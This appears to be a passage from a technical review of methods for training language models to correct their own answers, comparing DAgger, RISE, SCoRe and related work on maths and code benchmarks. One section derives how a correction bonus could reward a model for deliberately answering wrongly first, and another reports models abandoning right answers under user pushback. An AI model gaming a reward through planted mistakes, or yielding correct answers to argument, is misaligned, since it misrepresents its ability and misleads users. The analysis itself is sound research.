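Pair-SFT did almost as well as SCoRe on the repair test. But when it revised its own programs, it fixed only about 10% of the wrong ones, compared with 17% for the untrained model and 32% for SCoRe.

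Pair-SFT's loss of 1.8 points has a standard error of about 2.5, so it is not enough to conclude that revision made its programs worse. The 14-point gap between Pair-SFT and SCoRe is more than three standard errors, which is much stronger evidence that the two methods differ.

Repairing PaLM 2's programs may also be easier for reasons unrelated to correction. If Gemini can already solve a task that PaLM 2 failed, it can ignore the faulty program and write a new one. When it revises its own work, every wrong program comes from a task it has just failed. Even before fine-tuning, Gemini repaired a much larger share of PaLM 2's programs than of its own. Pair-SFT's effect is more telling, since it improved Gemini's repair of PaLM 2's programs but not of its own.

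Distribution mismatch may not fully explain this. PaLM 2's mistakes were not in the training traces either, yet the trained model became better at repairing them. Models may have particular difficulty rejecting their own text, as Tsui's experiments with planted errors suggested. The code results show that skill at repairing another model's work is a poor measure of self-correction, but they do not isolate the cause.

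### Whose traces failed

In the SCoRe experiments, the answers used for both STaR and Pair-SFT came from earlier versions of the learner, starting with Gemini 1.5 Flash before fine-tuning. The traces became off-policy because training changed the learner while the recorded mistakes stayed the same. The experiments therefore did not test whether a model can learn from another model's corrections, though people sometimes summarise them as showing that it cannot.

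STaR's three rounds could reduce the distribution mismatch by collecting new traces from the updated model, as the original method does. But Kumar and colleagues conclude that on-policy data can fix only this mismatch, and that behaviour collapse needs a separate remedy.

In their work on RISE, Qu and colleagues give two reasons why imitating correction traces from a different model is not enough. The other model makes different errors from the learner, so its corrections may be irrelevant. Strong models are also often poor at improving their own answers, so their revisions may be bad examples even when the models can solve the problem.

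Their results for GPT-3.5 support the second reason. On GSM8K, voting over five successive attempts raised its score by 4.6 points over a single answer, while voting over five independent answers raised it by 14.2. This objection may matter less for newer models, since Stav and colleagues found that asking for a revision now often helps.

Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama2-7B on multi-attempt conversations generated by GPT-3.5, mainly to teach it the format before RISE training. This raised its first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from 10.5% to 32.9%. Voting over five successive attempts raised this to 39.2%, but five independent answers reached 45.4%. On MATH, five successive attempts did not improve on its first-attempt score of 5.5%. The fine-tuning made Llama2 much better at solving problems but taught it little about revising its answers. In a separate comparison, training on expert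 data plus the learner's own attempts worked better than training on expert data alone.

Some evidence suggests that another model's errors can be useful for training. Welleck and colleagues found that a corrector trained with one generator could improve a larger generator's outputs about as well as a corrector trained with that larger generator. Qu and colleagues found something similar when they trained Mistral-7B on RISE data built from Llama2-7B's attempts. It reached 62.7% on GSM8K after five attempts and a vote, compared with 59.2% when they used Mistral's own attempts. The difference is a little under two standard errors if the scores vary independently, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

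In the reverse swap, Llama2 gained more over its five attempts with data from Mistral's attempts than with data from its own, 18.1 points compared with 15.1. It still finished lower, at 45.2% compared with 50.7%, because its first-attempt score was 27.1% rather than 35.6%. Qu and colleagues suggest that a weaker model struggles to learn from a stronger model's mistakes. However, Mistral also gained slightly more with Llama2's data than with its own, 24.5 points compared with 23.9, so in these runs another model's mistakes were at least as useful for teaching revision as the learner's own. A more capable model supplied the corrections in every case, so the learner was never imitating another model's attempts to fix itself.

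## Supervised training on corrections of the model's own attempts

If saved mistakes go out of date as a model learns, one remedy is to keep collecting new ones. Robotics researchers faced this problem well before language model researchers did. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The program learned to predict a human player's steering from a small image of the screen. The kart kept falling off the track, and recording more laps did not help, because the player's laps were nearly all alike and contained little about how to get back on course after a steering error.

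### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

The solution that Ross and colleagues proposed was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A state, in their terms, is the situation in which the policy has to act, such as the view of the track at one moment. DAgger works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy to imitate the recordings.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the states it reaches.
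3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the data collected so far, and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on validation data.

In step 2, the expert can take over some of the actions at random, less often in each round. Early policies make many mistakes that later ones won't, so the expert's actions help keep the data from filling with states that become irrelevant as the policy improves.

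After 15 rounds, each adding one lap of new data, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. Another test used the game Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A policy that only imitated the expert often got stuck against obstacles, a position that never came up in the expert's play. DAgger collected those positions and taught the policy to get out of them.

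The benefit was smaller in a test on handwritten words, where the policy read one letter at a time and used its previous prediction to help identify the next letter. Plain imitation got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger got 85.5%. An earlier error did less harm here because the policy still had the image of each new letter.

### How quickly errors add up

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π. If a policy disagrees with the expert π* in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, then

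J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The square appears because the policy has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. For a policy whose error rate is ε in the states that it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues prove a different bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

A simple example shows the difference. A program has to write 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for 100 symbols. It could write the opposite of the previous symbol, or it could check whether the position is odd or even. Both rules fit the expert's recordings perfectly. Suppose it learns the first rule and slips 1% of the time. After a slip, every symbol is wrong until another slip puts the program back in step, so the chance of a wrong symbol at position t is

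(1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ) / 2.

This adds up to an average of 0.52 wrong symbols over 10 positions and 28.7 over 100, so a task 10 times as long produces about 55 times as many mistakes. The totals match a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from earlier work on sequence prediction.

With DAgger, the expert would also label sequences that are already out of step. These labels would follow the position and contradict the rule of writing the opposite, so training on them would favor the rule based on position. If the program then errs in 1% of the states it reaches itself, it makes 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake on average. Here u is 1, because the expert can write the correct next symbol whatever came before.

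DAgger's guarantee that training will find such a policy rests on several assumptions:

- An expert is available to label any state the learner reaches.
- The expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than the one for plain imitation.
- Some policy that the learner can represent has a low error rate on all the states visited during training.
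- The training loss is bounded and strongly convex, which roughly means that it has a single lowest point and curves upwards around it. Other training methods also qualify if their average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy.
- Training runs for about uT rounds, with enough data in each.

A language model's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem is a reason to try the method on language models but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

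More recent theory also makes plain imitation look better than the T² bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which language models use in fine-tuning. They assumed a deterministic expert, a learner that can represent the expert exactly, and one set of weights for all steps. Under these conditions, the chance that the learner departs from the expert at some point in a run need not grow with the run's length. A run with a departure loses at most T, so the expected loss grows only linearly. They also proved that consulting the expert during training cannot improve on this without further assumptions.

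These conditions are unlikely to hold when a small language model learns from a larger one. The small model may be unable to represent its teacher exactly, and the teacher usually samples its replies at random. For random experts, Foster and colleagues find that growth with the square of T is sometimes unavoidable. They also expect that consulting the expert has real practical benefits and that current theory is too coarse to explain them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a language model needs corrections of its own mistakes.

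### How RISE turns one problem into several decisions

DAgger is in use for language models today. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, for example, train software agents on states reached by a mixture of student and teacher actions. RISE applied a similar idea to self-correction. Qu and colleagues treat each maths problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a task with several steps:

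- The state is the problem, the attempts so far and the requests to try again.
- An action is a complete solution.
- The next state is the same text with the new solution and another request added.
- The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

Each action is a whole solution, so five attempts make a task of only five steps, and errors have few chances to compound across attempts. The main idea RISE takes from DAgger is training on states that the learner itself produced.

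In training round i, the current model makes up to i attempts at each problem and stops if it gets one right. If all are wrong, GPT-3.5 receives the whole conversation and writes five replies, and the team keeps one with the highest reward. In the first round, a typical training example is therefore one wrong attempt by the model followed by a correction from GPT-3.5. If the model did as well on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems as on the test set, it would have needed GPT-3.5's help with about 5,000 of them.

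In a version without a teacher, the learner writes 16 replies itself and the team keeps the best one. Both versions need an answer key during training to identify the correct replies.

For Llama2-7B, Qu and colleagues collected the first round's attempts from the model they had already fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's conversations. After each round, they went back to the base model and trained it on the data from all rounds so far, which worked better than continuing from the previous round's model. As in DAgger, older mistakes stay in the dataset, so after the second round some of the data come from an earlier version of the learner.

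### Learning from both right and wrong attempts

DAgger treats the expert's answer as correct, but all five of GPT-3.5's replies may be wrong. RISE therefore uses reward-weighted regression, a form of supervised learning that gives better responses more influence. It maximises the average over training conversations of

Σₜ log π(ỹₜ | sₜ) × exp(rₜ / τ),

where sₜ is the state before attempt t, ỹₜ is the response in the training data and rₜ is its reward. The temperature τ sets how strongly the reward affects the weight. With τ = 1, a right response has a weight of e, or 2.72, and a wrong one has a weight of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would weight them equally, while STaR's filter gives wrong responses a weight of 0.

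In early experiments, this formula put too much weight on easy problems, because the model already got high rewards on them. Qu and colleagues corrected for this by centring the weights on the average for each problem, much as in an earlier method called advantage-weighted regression. In that method, the weight is exp((r − r̄) / τ), where r̄ is the average reward for the problem. With τ = 1, two problems would give these weights:

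| Response | Reward | Weight before centring | Weight after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved on the first attempt | 1 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Wrong first attempt at a harder problem | 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Correction of that attempt | 1 | 2.72 | 1.65 |

Before centring, a correction counts no more than an answer that was right immediately. Afterwards, it counts 65% more.

The wrong attempt has a positive weight, so the model still imitates it slightly. But Qu and colleagues got better results from training on all the data than from keeping only successful conversations or only right responses. Filtering leaves fewer examples, so part of the difference may come from the amount of data. In a separate comparison, the model did better on later attempts when responses were weighted by reward than when they were all weighted equally.

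### Results with GPT-3.5 as the teacher

These are the results for Llama2-7B on GSM8K, scored without an answer checker:

| Stage | First attempt | Vote over five successive attempts | Gain | Vote over five independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5% | 11.1% | +0.6 | 22.8% |
| After fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's conversations | 32.9% | 39.2% | +6.3 | 45.4% |
| After one round of RISE | 35.6% | 50.7% | +15.1 | 49.7% |
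| After two rounds of RISE | 37.3% | 55.0% | +17.7 | 51.0% |

The two rounds of RISE raised first-attempt accuracy by 4.4 points and the score after five successive attempts by 15.8, so most of the improvement came from what the model did after its first attempt. Before the two rounds, asking for revisions scored 6.2 points lower than sampling independent answers, and afterward it scored 4 points higher. With 1,319 test problems, that 4-point lead is about two standard errors if the two scores vary independently. The 1-point lead after the first round could easily be chance.

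The evidence from Mistral-7B is stronger. After one round, the model scored 59.2% with successive attempts and 50.6% with independent ones, a difference of more than four standard errors.

On MATH, Llama2 had gained nothing from revising its answers after the initial fine-tuning. After one round of RISE, its accuracy rose from 6.3% on the first attempt to 9.7% after five, and after two rounds it rose from 5.8% to 10.4%. Independent attempts also reached 10.4% after the second round, so revision had no advantage over sampling. Mistral again did better, improving from 6.7% to 18.4% with revision, compared with 9.5% for independent attempts.

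The improvement from the first round to the second does not show that fresh mistakes were the cause, because the second round also added training examples and longer conversations, with up to two failed attempts before the correction. Qu and colleagues did not test adding the same amount of data from an unchanged learner.

These scores measure correction only indirectly because they involve voting, but other results suggest that the model did learn to revise. After one round, Llama2 changed 12.3% of its right answers to wrong ones at the first revision and 3.9% at the last. When an answer checker stopped the model at its first right answer, five successive attempts solved more problems than five independent ones. Neither the untrained model nor the one with only the initial fine-tuning showed this advantage.

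Qu and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts give the model extra computation to draw on. To test this, they measured the training loss on correct solutions and found that it was lower when the earlier attempts were in context. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because copying from a wrong attempt can also lower the loss.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Qu and colleagues tested whether RISE worked simply because GPT-3.5's answers are good training material. They fine-tuned Llama2 on those answers as single answers, with no failed attempts before them. When they used only the correct answers, the model scored 27.4% on its first attempt at GSM8K and 34.0% after five. This 6.6-point gain is close to the gain from the initial fine-tuning and far below RISE's 17.7. The control also changed the format and the weighting, so it does not isolate the effect of showing the model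 its own mistakes.

Qu and colleagues found that adding the learner's own attempts to expert data helped, and that the learner learned more from right answers placed after failed attempts than from the same kind of answer directly after the question. Both results support the idea behind DAgger, that the learner should practise in the situations it will face.

They do not show that the mistakes must be the learner's own, since Mistral gained as much from Llama2's mistakes. Training on a small model's real attempts followed by better answers may matter more than whether the attempts came from the learner itself.

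The skill carried over to some new problems. A Llama2 model trained only on MATH improved from 19.3% to 32.6% over five attempts on GSM8K. But a model trained on the easier GSM8K barely improved by revising its answers on MATH, going from 4.3% to 4.4%.

The improvement from RISE carried over less well to a different prompt. After two rounds of RISE, the same Llama2 model was given Self-Refine prompts, which told it to find an error in its solution before rewriting it. Its GSM8K score fell from 37.3% to 33.3% over three attempts. RISE had made the model better at responding to the simple request to try again that it saw in training, but not at criticising its own work when asked.

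### Without a stronger teacher

The results were weaker when the learner supplied its own corrections. Qu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using one round of training and no initial fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's conversations.

| Model | First attempt | Vote over five successive attempts | Vote over five independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B before training | 45.3% | 52.5% | 69.7% |
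| Llama-3-8B after training | 65.6% | 73.8% | 80.7% |
| Mistral-7B before training | 33.7% | 39.0% | 49.4% |
| Mistral-7B after training | 36.8% | 39.5% | 44.4% |

After training, Llama-3 gained 8.2 points over five attempts, compared with 7.2 before training, a difference well within the noise. Its first attempts improved much more, by 20.3 points. Five independent answers were still clearly better than five revisions.

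The Llama-3 result can also be read more favourably. The model made fewer first-attempt errors after training, so the same five-attempt gain in points equalled 24% of them, up from 13% before training. For independent attempts, the figure stayed at about 44%. Training may therefore have improved revision somewhat, though one run with voted scores is not enough to establish this.

Mistral's result is harder to interpret because the published figures conflict. The paper reports a gain of 6.6 points after training, but the accuracies beside it, 36.8% and 39.5%, differ by only 2.7 points. The accuracy of a vote over Mistral's independent answers fell by 5 points.

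Qu and colleagues expected slow progress in this version because the training targets are the best of 16 samples from the learner, and the model must learn to match that standard with a single reply before it can exceed it. They had enough compute for only one round and suggest that more rounds or fully online reinforcement learning would help.

Copying may be another obstacle, since the learner's corrections probably repeat more of its first attempt than GPT-3.5's corrections do. The team did not measure edit distances, so this explanation is untested.

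Training with GPT-3.5's help raised Llama2's score after five successive attempts from 11.1% to 55.0%. Imitating GPT-3.5's conversations accounted for 28.1 points of that gain, and the two rounds that used Llama2's own attempts added the other 15.8. Those rounds are good evidence that a model can learn to revise through supervised training on its own attempts, without the policy-gradient updates of reinforcement learning. But GPT-3.5 also wrote the corrections in those rounds, and Qu and colleagues describe the method as using a teacher's answers to show a small model how to improve its responses. The experiments without a teacher are too limited to show that a model can learn this alone.

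## Multi-turn reinforcement learning and what it needs to work

Qu and colleagues suggested that fully online reinforcement learning might help a model that has no teacher. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini models. The model trained on attempts it had just generated, so the mistakes it learned from were current, and a verifier supplied the rewards. The plain version of this method still did not teach the model to correct itself, so the team developed SCoRe to try to fix this.

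### Why plain reinforcement learning stops correcting

In the plain version, the model made two attempts at each training problem and earned a reward only for the second. The team used a policy-gradient method, which moves the weights in the direction

(reward − baseline) × ∇ log π(attempt | context).

The baseline is the average reward of other attempts at the same problem. Training makes attempts that score above this average more probable and those that score below it less probable. Because only second attempts received a reward, the team expected them to become better than first attempts.

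Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model also changed its answer less often as training went on. First attempts could improve without a reward of their own because the same weights produce both attempts.

When only the final answer is rewarded, a model earns 1 on a training problem whether it corrects a wrong first answer or repeats a right one. If the first answer is rewarded too, repeating a right answer earns 2 and correcting a wrong one still earns 1. Correction becomes more valuable only on new problems, where the model makes fresh mistakes. During training, the model sees the same problems many times and can learn to get them right on the first attempt.

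Kumar and colleagues compare this with a known problem in meta-learning, which trains models to adapt to new tasks from a few examples. A model that can memorise all its training tasks can solve them without learning from the examples.

Copying is probably also easier to discover than correcting. Untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 11.2 points by revising, so it could avoid that loss by leaving every answer unchanged. Once a model does this, training has few corrections to reinforce. If it changes 1% of its wrong answers and one change in ten is right, only one wrong first attempt in 1,000 is corrected.

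### How SCoRe makes copying less attractive

SCoRe trains in two stages. Both use a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy π has moved from a fixed reference policy π₀, here the starting model. For a problem x, it is the average of

log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

over the attempts y that π writes. The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical. If π typically gives its own solutions 22,000 times the probability that π₀ gives them, the divergence is 10, the natural logarithm of 22,000.

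Stage I maximises the average of

r₂ − β₂ × KL₁,

where r₂ is 1 if the second attempt is right and 0 otherwise, and KL₁ is the divergence for the first attempt. For mathematics β₂ was 0.1, so a divergence of 10 would cost as much as a right answer earns. The penalty keeps first attempts close to what the starting model would write. A model that copies them can do little better than the starting model's first-attempt accuracy, so it has to turn wrong answers into right ones to earn more. In this stage, the gap between the attempts grew much more than in the plain version, and the model went on changing its answers.

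Stage II continues from the Stage I weights and rewards both attempts. It maximises the average of

r₁ + r₂ + a(r₂ − r₁) − β₁(KL₁ + KL₂),

with a = 10 and β₁ = 0.01. (The weaker penalty, β₁, also applies in Stage I.) The term a(r₂ − r₁) is a form of reward shaping, a bonus or penalty that steers what the model learns. Kumar and colleagues apply it only to the second attempt, while the first attempt receives only its own reward:

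| First attempt → second attempt | Reward for the first | Reward for the second without the bonus | Reward for the second with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Right → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | 0 | −10 |

In some runs, the team also used stored first attempts, which they found especially helpful when training data were limited.

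The two main runs used these settings:

| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Training steps | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Batch size | 512 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |
| Sampling temperature in training | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| β₂ (first attempt, Stage I) | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| β₁ (both attempts) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| a | 10 | 10 |

If a batch of 512 means 512 two-attempt rollouts and the 3,000 steps cover both stages, the mathematics run needed about 1.5 million rollouts, or 3.1 million solutions. That is 128 rollouts for each of the 12,000 training problems, 4,500 of which came from the original MATH test set. The verifier has to check one solution per rollout in Stage I and two in Stage II, so it made between 1.5 and 3.1 million checks.

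Comparing two final answers takes almost no compute. On the same assumptions, the code run needed only 192,000 rollouts, but the verifier had to run each program against its tests.

### Gains in mathematics and code

On the 500 MATH test problems, SCoRe got 60.0% right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. It corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones. The gain of 4.4 points has a standard error of 1.2, so it is unlikely to be due to the particular problems tested. SCoRe changed no right answers to wrong ones on the two easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels.

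The paper's headline result is a 15.6-point improvement over the untrained model. Of that, 14.4 points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 come from fixing more wrong answers. However, SCoRe had fewer wrong answers to fix, and it fixed 14.5% of them, compared with 9.7% for the untrained model.

Pair-SFT, which was fine-tuned on recorded traces, gained 1.8 points from revising. SCoRe gained 2.6 points more than that, 0.4 from correcting more wrong answers and 2.2 from spoiling fewer right ones. If the statistical errors in the two gains are independent, the 2.6-point difference is about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. SCoRe's final accuracy was 10.2 points higher than Pair-SFT's, a much clearer difference, but 7.6 of those points were already there at the first attempt.

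On this test, SCoRe changed 36 answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, while Pair-SFT changed 45. SCoRe did better because a larger share of its changes were fixes (81% compared with 60%), a difference of about two standard errors.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers is a harder baseline to beat. Kumar and colleagues trained the same model that way, and it got 61.8% of its first attempts right. SCoRe's final score is only 2.6 points higher, and it takes two attempts to reach it. (In the team's voting test, however, SCoRe's revisions were a better use of computation than extra independent answers.)

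The evidence from code is stronger. On HumanEval's 164 problems, SCoRe scored 52.4% on first attempts and 64.6% after revising, and this gain exceeds Pair-SFT's by more than three standard errors. Its first attempts were slightly worse than the untrained model's 53.7%, so the improvement came from revising. The untrained model gained 3.0 points from revising, and SCoRe's gain was 9.1 points larger, a difference of about two standard errors.

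One HumanEval task requires a function that counts the even and odd digits of a number. SCoRe's first program could not handle the minus sign in −12. The revision fixed this by taking the absolute value before counting, without changing the rest of the program.

The verifier for mathematics checks only the final answer, so a revision can earn full reward with bad reasoning. In one published example, the model had to find integer roots whose product is 33 or −33. Its revision reached the right answer, 14, but one case it considered has roots with a product of −99.

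The team reports no repeated training runs or error bars, so the standard errors above reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. However, the team used training reward to choose which version of each model to keep, so it did not pick the one that happened to score best on the test.

### Which parts of SCoRe mattered

The team also trained versions of SCoRe with one part removed or replaced and tested them on MATH:

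| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Training on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus in Stage II | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| No fresh first attempts | 60.4% | 60.6% | +0.2 |

If each version changed about as many answers as full SCoRe did, the difference between any two gains has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Training on single answers clearly did not teach revision. Removing fresh first attempts reduced the gain by 4.2 points, about 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that practising on current mistakes matters.

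Removing Stage I lowered the score by 2.2 points, and removing the bonus lowered it by 1.8. These differences are close to one standard error, so the results do not establish that SCoRe needs both safeguards. Each of these versions kept the other safeguard. Kumar and colleagues published only training curves for the plain version, which has neither.

The version with STaR comes closest to comparing imitation with reinforcement learning. It started from the same Stage I model, then imitated successful rollouts instead of using policy-gradient updates. Its gain from revising was half that of full SCoRe, but the difference is again within the noise. Its final accuracy was 6 points lower, about two standard errors if the scores vary independently. These results are some evidence that reinforcement learning raises accuracy, but weaker evidence that it teaches better revision.

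### More than two attempts

Kumar and colleagues trained the main models on two attempts but also tested them on up to ten. SCoRe's accuracy on MATH rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. They think the plateau is probably because the responses drift away from those in training as revisions accumulate. After several revisions, the model has a longer history in context than it had in training, so distribution mismatch can occur even with a method that uses fresh data.

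In the 2025 version of the paper, the team extended training to three attempts with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They split Stage I in two. The first part rewarded the second attempt while holding the first near the starting model, and the next part rewarded the third attempt while holding the first two in place. The MATH results were:

| Training so far | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
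|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| Stage I for the second attempt | 17.6% | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| Stage I for the third attempt | 16.6% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| Stage II | 23.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |

Stage I worked as intended, with a gain of 6.6 points over three attempts. Stage II then raised the first attempt by 6.4 points but the third by only 0.8, so the gain from revising fell to 1 point. The problems the model still got wrong may have been harder, but the smaller gain is also consistent with a partial return of behaviour collapse despite the bonus.

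On Functional MATH, a variant of the test, Stage II also reduced the gain over three attempts, from 7.1 points to 2.2.

### What the correction bonus rewards

A bonus for correcting mistakes could encourage a model to make them on purpose, depending on how much of the later reward counts towards the first attempt. Kumar and colleagues do not give the calculation below, but it follows from their definition of the bonus.

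Suppose training credits the first attempt with its own reward plus the second attempt's reward multiplied by a discount g, a number between 0 and 1. The first attempt's total return is

r₁ + g[r₂ + a(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − ga)r₁ + g(1 + a)r₂.

If the second attempt is right, a right first attempt earns 1 − ga more than a wrong one. When ga exceeds 1, this difference is negative, so training penalises the model for getting the first attempt right. With a = 10, that happens at any discount g above 0.1.

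The table gives the first attempt's return with a = 10. The returns in the last column include an extra reward of a × r₁ for the first attempt.

| First attempt → second attempt | g = 0 | g = 1 | g = 1 with the extra payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right → right | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −9 | 1 |

At g = 1, a model that can solve a problem gets a reward of 11 for first writing a wrong answer and then correcting it, but 2 for answering correctly both times. That incentive would be dangerous for an agent whose first mistake has real consequences.

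SCoRe avoids it by using g = 0. The first attempt then earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever happens next.

The choice of g = 0 also changes what the bonus does. While training updates the second attempt, the first attempt is fixed text in the context. The second attempt's reward is

r₂ + a(r₂ − r₁) = (1 + a)r₂ − a × r₁,

and nothing the model writes in the second attempt can change the last term. That term therefore contributes zero to the update on average, because the probabilities of all possible second attempts always add up to 1:

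Σ π(y₂ | x, y₁, p) × ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁, p) = ∇ Σ π(y₂ | x, y₁, p) = ∇1 = 0.

On average, then, the bonus has the same effect as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 1 + a, or 11. After a wrong first attempt, the model earns 11 for fixing the answer and 0 for failing to. After a correct first attempt, it earns 1 for keeping the answer and loses 10 for breaking it. A correct second attempt earns 11 more than a wrong one in both cases, so the bonus does not favour fixing wrong answers over keeping correct ones. But it gives second attempts more influence over the shared weights and makes the KL penalty on them 11 times weaker relative to the reward.

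The term with r₁ can still make individual updates less noisy. It works like a baseline for each first attempt, so a repeated right answer earns only 1 and the large rewards and penalties go to changes. This may explain part of the bonus's benefit, if the 1.8 points in the MATH test were not chance. But since multiplying r₂ by 11 leaves the tie between correcting and copying in place, preventing collapse probably depends more on Stage I. (The calculation is exact for simple policy gradients. Methods that clip updates or rescale rewards can depart from it.)

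When the team tried a discount above 0, with g = 0.8 and a = 1, the model collapsed into copying, just as in the plain version. The formula is consistent with that result, since 1 − ga is 0.2 and a right first attempt still earns slightly more than a wrong one that the model later fixes. The test does not show what would happen with g = 0.8 and a = 10, where 1 − ga is −7.

The extra payment in the last column makes it possible to credit the first attempt with later rewards safely. The a × r₁ that a right first attempt receives cancels the a × r₁ that the bonus later takes away. What remains at g = 1 is

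r₁ + (1 + a)r₂,

so a right first answer is always worth 1 more than a wrong one with the same outcome afterwards.

This is an example of potential-based shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals the change in some score assigned to each state. Here the score is *a* times the correctness of the latest attempt. The theorem also requires the score to return to 0 at the end, which would cancel the bonus over the whole rollout. Without that last step, the second attempt keeps its extra weight. The extra reward removes the reason to make deliberate mistakes, but it does not prevent collapse, because a model still gets the highest return by answering correctly the first time and changing nothing.

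Other researchers adjust how rewards pass between attempts. According to *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a paper on turning chart images into code, an earlier method, CoCoS, encourages self-correction by carefully choosing the first attempt's discount.

### Independent tests of SCoRe

Kumar and colleagues presented their work as a talk at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but they did not release their trained models. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, wrote their own version of SCoRe because the official code was not public. They compared it with plain multi-turn reinforcement learning and with PAG, their own method. They used smaller open models and PPO, a different policy-gradient algorithm. Each score below is an average over 32 samples per problem:

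| Model and test | Single-answer training, first attempt | Plain multi-turn training, first → second | SCoRe, first → second | PAG, first → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 61.6% | 62.1% → 64.0% | 61.9% → 63.9% | 62.2% → 65.2% |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 32.4% | 33.3% → 35.4% | 32.0% → 35.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four mathematics tests | 34.7% | 35.8% → 36.9% | 34.8% → 37.4% | 36.3% → 38.3% |

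SCoRe again raised accuracy from the first attempt to the second, by 2.0 to 3.2 points. Its final accuracy was 2.3 to 2.8 points above the first attempt of a model trained on single answers, close to the 2.6 points in the original experiment. The benefit of a second attempt was modest but consistent across four models.

The collapse recurred only in part. Under plain multi-turn training, Qwen2.5-1.5B soon stopped changing most of its answers, and SCoRe reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Models given plain multi-turn training still gained 1.1 to 2.1 points from revising. Their final scores matched SCoRe's on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama3-8B and were half a point lower on Qwen2.5-7B.

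SCoRe's extra stage and bonus made little difference to final accuracy in these experiments. The comparison is limited because Jiang and colleagues had an interest in their own method, used a different algorithm, and reported no repeated training runs. SCoRe's settings may also need adjusting for small models.

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) used SCoRe to train Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, with three random seeds each. They followed the original recipe, including its two stages and a = 10, but trained for only 250 and 100 steps. First-answer accuracy, averaged over nine tests, rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma.

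Across seeds, SCoRe's average score had a standard deviation of 0.3 points for Qwen and 3.7 points for Gemma. On one test of school mathematics, the standard deviation for Gemma was 10.8 points. The other training methods in the study varied by at most 0.5 points on average for Gemma, so SCoRe seems to have been unstable there. These figures are for first answers and don't measure how much the gain from revising would vary. Still, with variation this large, the size of SCoRe's effect is uncertain when it is estimated from a single training run, as in the original paper.

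The study mainly tested whether models keep right answers when someone argues against them. Gemini-3.8-flash wrote an argument against each first answer from the untrained model, and the untrained and trained models then chose a final answer. When the first answer was right and the argument supported a wrong one, untrained Qwen ended with the right answer 30.6% of the time and the SCoRe version 26.9%. For Gemma, the figures were 7.2% and 7.9%.

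SCoRe's training uses only a neutral request to check for errors. Users who disagree with a model often give a reason, and responding to that reason is a different and harder task, which the training did not prepare these models for.

### Asking the model for a verdict first

SCoRe always has the model make a second attempt, even when the first was right. PAG has the model judge its first answer and revise it only if it decides the answer is wrong. Training rewards correct verdicts as well as correct answers. When Jiang and colleagues made the model revise regardless of its verdict, it again quickly stopped changing its answers.

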